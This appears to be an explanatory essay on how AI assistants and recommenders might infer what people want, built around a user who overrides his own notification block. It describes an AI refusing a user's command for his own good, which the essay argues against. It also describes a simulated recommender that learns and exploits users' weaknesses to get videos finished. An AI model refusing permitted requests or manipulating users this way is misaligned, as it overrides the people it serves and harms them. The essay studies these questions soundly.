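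Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues compared stated and revealed preferences on Twitter. They asked users to rate posts picked for them by the platform's engagement-based algorithm and posts from a chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm had picked. When the researchers re-ranked posts by what users said they wanted, angry and partisan posts became less common. But the new ranking also seemed to favour posts from the user's own side, so it may have strengthened echo chambers. Stated preferences can also be biased, as the Netflix watch lists full of highbrow films suggest.

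A system that ranks videos by both clicks and survey answers needs a weight for each. Suppose a user has a 60 per cent chance of clicking on one video and a 20 per cent chance of calling it worthwhile afterwards. For a second video, the chances are 30 and 70 per cent. The first video ranks higher if clicks get more than 62.5 per cent of the weight, and the second ranks higher if they get less. Neither the clicks nor the survey answers can show what the weight should be.

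### Which methods could run in an assistant

The experiment by Allcott and colleagues provides the strongest evidence, because it randomly assigned participants and measured their real behaviour on their own phones. Rambachan's test is not far behind.

It uses real decisions and makes its assumptions explicit, but it works only where someone later learns the outcome. The recommender studies come next, showing that stated and observed preferences differ on real platforms, but not that people are better off when a system follows their stated preferences. The Facebook comparison covers only two features of one platform. For response times, the laboratory evidence on simple choices is old and solid, but the gains for AI training come mainly from simulations, and the test on real raters of language models failed. Bernheim and Rangel's rule is a piece of logic, so the open question is how many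 comparisons it would settle for a real person.

The methods rank differently by ease of use. Recording how options are framed takes little effort, and an assistant could vary the order in which it shows options to see whether that changes the choice. It could let users set their own limits and record any overrides. It could ask a small random sample of users, a few days later, whether they were glad of what they got. Response times are often already available, since *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that even experiments that aren't about timing usually have time stamps. But a user who answers slowly may be doing something else, so an assistant should give response times little weight. Payments and tests for prediction mistakes belong in separate studies, whose results developers could build into the assistant's model of its users.

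Offering the grocery shopper a weekly limit on chocolate would probably be the most informative addition to the app. If she never sets one, temptation becomes a less likely explanation of her afternoon choices, though she may not have noticed the offer. If she sets a limit of two bars and overrides it every Thursday, the app has good evidence that she is in conflict with herself, but it must still decide what to send her.

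## Who decides that a choice was a mistake

If the shopper sets a limit in an app and then overrides it every Thursday, the app has to follow either the limit or the override. Any assistant that accepts standing instructions can face the same conflict, and economists and philosophers disagree about how to resolve it.

Suppose that on Sunday afternoon a man tells his phone's assistant to block notifications after eight in the evening, because he wants to read more and sleep better. At half past nine on Wednesday he tells it to unblock them and gives no reason. He may be bored and tempted by the messages he knows are waiting. His sister may be about to have a baby. Or he may have found that the block makes him anxious, in which case Sunday's request was the mistake. As Mindermann and Armstrong proved, even a complete record of his behaviour couldn't show which explanation is right without a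 normative assumption.

### Doing what he asks now

The simplest policy is to unblock the notifications because he asked. It is his phone and his evening, and an assistant that refuses for his own good is paternalistic, even if it correctly predicts that he will regret the change. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) note in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* that people who argue for full autonomy often assume that choices contain no error, or too little to justify interfering.

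The policy can be sensible even if he is probably making a mistake. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that he is just tempted, in which case granting the request loses him 2 points' worth of sleep. There is a 30 per cent chance that he has a good reason, in which case refusing loses him 20 points. Granting the request loses 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points on average, and refusing it loses 0.3 × 20 = 6. Granting it is better unless the chance of a good reason is below about 9 per cent. He also knows whether his sister is in hospital and the assistant doesn't, which is a strong argument for doing as he says.

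But Sunday's request was also an expressed choice, and he made it to affect evenings like this one. The rule "follow his choice" doesn't specify which of the two the assistant should follow. If the assistant always follows the latest choice, it can't help him with self-control.

A defender of this view can reply that a machine should follow the latest instruction, even an unwise one, because somebody must be able to overrule the machine. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) considers when a machine may refuse a command, and one example is a robot that refuses because its user is an alcoholic. The paper also calls for a chain of command that lets the user override the machine's objection, which makes a refusal more like a warning. The phone assistant could object once and then comply. The user could also have asked on Sunday for a block that takes ten minutes to lift, so the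 delay would be his own choice.

### Helping him reach his own view

Ludwig and colleagues want a policy that allows for mistakes without assuming that everybody makes the same one. They define a person's error as

ε(X) = D(X) − D*(X)

Here D is the decision he actually makes and X stands for his preferences and circumstances. D* is the decision he would make if he had all the information he could feasibly get at the time, understood the situation and thought it through carefully.

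Suppose three colleagues each pay 3 per cent of their salary into a pension. After careful thought, the first would pay 6 per cent, the second would stay at 3, and the third would pay nothing because she is about to be evicted. Subtracting what each would choose on reflection from what they pay now gives errors of −3, 0 and +3 percentage points. Someone who trusts revealed preferences would leave all three alone. A default of 6 per cent helps the first but moves the other two further from what they would choose on reflection. A recommender system that copies what similar people chose would recommend 3 per cent to everyone. This method relies on errors averaging out at zero, and they do here, but the recommendation is right only for the second colleague.

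Ludwig and colleagues propose instead that an algorithm should act as a "thought partner" and help each person reach "reflective equilibrium". They take the term from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it for considered moral judgements, and extend it to everyday decisions. It is close to the reflective preference described in earlier sections. The standard doesn't require anyone to foresee the future, so a choice can meet it and still turn out badly. The algorithm can also do some of the thinking for the person.

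A thought partner can explain what the options mean, make predictions and point out psychological traps. On Wednesday evening, the assistant might tell the man that he has six messages waiting, all from a group chat, and that he stayed up past midnight the last two times he lifted a block. It might offer to let through only calls from his family. If he still wants everything unblocked, the assistant does as he asks.

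The best evidence for this kind of help comes from programmes run by people rather than AI. In New York City, 47 per cent of people who received a summons for a low-level offence failed to appear in court. Researchers redesigned the form to put the time and place near the top, which cut missed appearances by 7 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. A court that inferred preferences from behaviour would have concluded that these people wanted to skip their hearings, when some had just not understood the form. Ludwig and colleagues gave the original form to a language model, which produced a much clearer summary within seconds, but they did not test the summary on people with a court date.

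Their main model for a thought partner is Save More Tomorrow, a pension programme that Thaler and Benartzi described in 2004. A financial consultant offered to talk through savings with 315 employees, and 286 accepted. Of those who met him, 28 per cent raised their contributions immediately, 56 per cent chose to start at their next pay rise, and 16 per cent chose no increase. The variety is encouraging, since most of the employees Madrian and Shea studied had kept the default rate. But the consultant influenced these choices. His software usually recommended the maximum the plan allowed, and he found that the average worker who saw that figure did nothing. He therefore limited the suggested increase to 5 per cent unless people said they were willing to go higher. Another adviser with a different limit might have led the same people to different "considered" choices.

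In a randomised trial with 2,070 Chicago police officers, simulator training that gave them practice in ambiguous situations and feedback on their errors reduced their non-lethal use of force by 23 per cent. This is good evidence that software can help change how people decide, but it doesn't show that the officers came closer to what they themselves would choose on reflection. The trial had a public goal that didn't depend on their preferences.

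Ludwig and colleagues suggest measuring progress towards reflective equilibrium by testing whether a decision is stable. Developers would give a small random sample of users extra suggestions or a different framing. They might remind some people of the reason for the block, and tell others that a friend may be trying to reach them. If people decide the same way regardless, the developers can assume in some circumstances that the decision is considered.

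Ludwig and colleagues call the test imperfect, and it could fail in two ways. Someone with a strong craving may insist on unblocking the phone whatever the assistant tells him, and a thoughtful person may change his mind because the new suggestion contains a good reason. The test seems more useful for finding choices that depend on wording than for showing that the rest are wise. Still, anyone who sets a default also assumes something about what people would choose on reflection, usually without testing it.

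### Whether there is a view to reach

A thought partner can help people find their considered preferences only if they have them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that people always do. They criticise "preference purification", in which an economist treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes.

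In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had already been given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Being given a mug first is a poor reason to value it twice as much, so something seems irrational. But the experiment doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

Formal theories of rational choice often show that two choices conflict without showing which one is the mistake. A pair of imaginary gambles devised by Maurice Allais is an example. In the first choice, one option is $500,000 for certain. The other gives a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many people take the certain money. The second choice removes an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 from both options, leaving an 11 per cent chance of $500,000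 against a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000. Many of the same people now choose the chance at the larger prize. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, the part that both options share should make no difference, so the two answers conflict, but the theory doesn't determine which one to change.

Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists use psychology to explain the errors but take the inner agent's good reasoning for granted. Identifying this agent with System 2, psychologists' name for slow, reflective thinking, doesn't help. That system probably evolved later, on top of faster and more automatic processes, and may only support them, so there is little reason to expect it to rank every option by itself.

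They test the idea by imagining a man called Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then give Joe unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control, and call this version SuperReasoner. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much good the fruit would do him, but he may have no formula for weighing pleasure against health. If he can't settle the question by reasoning, he makes no error by taking whichever is in front, as Joe does.

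The man with the phone could be in the same position. He may value both quiet evenings and staying in touch with friends, with no fixed way to trade one off against the other. He might then leave the block on if told "Your block is on until morning" and lift it if told "You have six messages", without either choice being a mistake. A thought partner that chose between these sentences would help create his preference, though it might seem to have discovered it.

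Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who pays more for the same amount has presumably made an error. Similarly, if the man unblocks his phone because he mistakenly thinks his boss has written, telling him the truth corrects that belief without changing his values.

In *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge that the philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose account of preferences they had examined at length, does not fully endorse the approach they attack. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that economists may rely on informed preferences. It answers both the objection about inner rational agents and the objection that nobody could reconstruct such preferences in practice.

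Someone can defend informed preferences without assuming that people rank every option, or rank them the same way in every context. The man may want quiet on work nights and company on Fridays, and still want both after careful thought. The SuperReasoner argument shows that some choices could be like the one between cake and fruit, not that most are. An assistant should therefore be able to conclude that a person has no settled preference. When it does, it has a reason to present the options neutrally and let the person pick, though no presentation is perfectly neutral.

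### Norms for an assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further, arguing that people's preferences can't be the target for an assistant that helps with many parts of life, because those preferences change and depend on context. It proposes that such a system instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which everyone affected should negotiate and agree on. Learning a reward function from behaviour would still suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on one scale, as they might when choosing a route to work.

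On this view, the right response to Wednesday's request depends on the system's role. A good secretary who had agreed on Sunday to hold a man's calls would probably remind him of that and then put them through. People who install an app specifically to keep them off their phones might reasonably expect it to make them wait. Neither the secretary nor the app has to work out which request shows what the person really wants.

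If the agreed standard includes acting in his interests, someone has to say what those are, which again raises the question of what he really wants. Agreement could also be hard to reach. Some people want an assistant that holds them to their resolutions, others would find it insufferable, and companies that profit from notifications will want a say too.

But people who disagree about what is good for someone can often agree about who may decide. Patients and doctors with very different values accept the rule that an adult may refuse treatment. A rule that lets the assistant remind him once, and then requires it to obey, could win similar support. He would sometimes lose a night's sleep under this rule, and its supporters would have to accept that in order to leave the decision to him.

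### What people say they want

In everyday speech, people expect listeners to correct their slips. Horter, in *Why We Need Fallible Humans in AI Alignment*, gives the example of someone who tells a robot carrying heavy groceries to "just toss it wherever" and watches it throw them at the wall. She is working on robots that follow the user's intention when an instruction seems mistaken, and that can check with the user first. If someone asks for a tomato and there are none in the house, the robot might offer a similar ingredient. If someone tells it to put the dishes in the dishwasher and some would be damaged, it might ask before loading them.

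*Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) suggests that what people expect depends on the stakes. When an error would be serious, they may want a robot to confirm what they mean, even if they only hinted at the request. According to the paper, a robot that keeps misreading people without asking can cause extreme frustration and resentment.

Ludwig and colleagues cite a survey of Americans aged 60 to 79 in which more than half said they should have saved more earlier in life. Their regret doesn't show that they would have wanted someone to overrule them at the time. They may also have forgotten what they needed the money for when they were younger.

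None of this is a reason for an assistant to keep the phone blocked. A person who says "blue mug" and means the green one wants the listener to correct the words, and will usually say so when asked, but the man with the phone meant exactly what he said. People want common sense about their slips, but that is little reason to correct their changes of mind.

### A system that knows the weak points

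To tell a slip or a temptation from a considered choice, a system needs to know where people go wrong, and it could use that knowledge against them. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong illustrate this danger with a simulated recommender that offers a user one of 1,000 videos each day and scores a point whenever the user watches it to the end.

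Each video has five features related to what people enjoy, such as genre and storyline, and five that exploit their irrationality, such as cliffhangers. Each user has five matching tastes and five matching weaknesses. The chance that a user finishes a video is

P(finish) = exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

Here Δ_R is the distance between the video's enjoyable features and the user's tastes, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. A close match on either makes the user more likely to finish the video, but only the match with tastes affects how much it is worth to the user. Compared with doing something else, watching is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² points, so the video is worth watching only if Δ_R² is below 0.1.

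Three invented videos show the conflict. The last column is the chance that the user finishes the video multiplied by its value to them, with an unfinished video counted as zero.

| Video | Δ_R² | Δ_p² | Chance of finishing | Value if finished | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: best match to tastes | 0.05 | 0.70 | 47% | 5 | 2.4 |
| B: best match to weaknesses | 0.15 | 0.10 | 78% | −5 | −3.9 |
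| C: good match to both | 0.06 | 0.30 | 70% | 4 | 2.8 |

A system that wants the user to finish picks B, although the user would be better off doing something else.

Gorman and Armstrong ran the full model with 150 simulated users. When a system had information about their tastes and weaknesses, users finished about 77 per cent of its videos, with an average value to them of about −2.4. When a system always chose the best match to their tastes, users finished only about 46 per cent of its videos, but the average value was about +3. Among the systems designed to get users to finish videos, the one that started with information only about weaknesses did the most harm, and the one that started with information only about tastes did the least. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that giving an AI system knowledge of people's irrationalities is more dangerous than giving it knowledge of their values,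 and that it should learn values directly instead of deducing them from biases and behaviour.

The model supports the narrower conclusion that knowledge of biases is harmful here because the recommender's goal is to get videos finished. The systems with values of −2.4 and +3 have different goals, and the first does harm even though it knows the users' tastes perfectly. A system that aimed for the users' benefit and knew their weaknesses would choose C in the table, which is better for them than A. On average, it could never do worse than the system that ignores weaknesses, because it could always pick the same video as that system.

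Keeping that knowledge from the system also protects users only temporarily. The recommender that started with only users' tastes learned their weaknesses from which videos they finished, and the videos it recommended became worse for them as it learned. All the systems that aimed to get users to finish videos moved towards the same harmful result. Learning people's values directly is also hard, because their statements about their values need interpreting too.

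Gorman and Armstrong's warning about timing is harder to answer. Developers improve a system's goals by trial and error, and the system may learn how to influence people before those goals are right. An assistant that knows the man's resolve weakens at half past nine could use this to help him keep the block. If its maker earned money from every notification he opened, it could use the same knowledge to choose when to offer to lift the block. Even the choice of C is questionable, because the system gets him to finish the video partly by playing on his weaknesses. Whether that counts as help or manipulation depends on what he wants, which is itself disputed.

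### What developers tell their models

Companies that build assistants have to give their models an answer to this question, and their written rules combine several of these views. Anthropic's constitution for Claude distinguishes a person's immediate desires from their final goals. On Wednesday evening, the man's immediate desire is to see the messages, and his final goal may still be to sleep better. The constitution's test of what a person would endorse on reflection concerns reliance on the model, and isn't enough by itself to decide whether to lift a block when he asks.

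OpenAI's explanation of its Model Spec emphasizes the "letter and spirit" of instructions. This works well when one instruction is incomplete. If the man had asked for quiet evenings without mentioning alarms, the model could infer that he still wanted the smoke detector to alert him. It helps less when two instructions conflict, because the spirit of Sunday's request is to keep the block on and the spirit of Wednesday's is to lift it. Under either company's wording, a model could reasonably remind him of Sunday's request and then lift the block, but it would still have to judge whether one reminder was enough.
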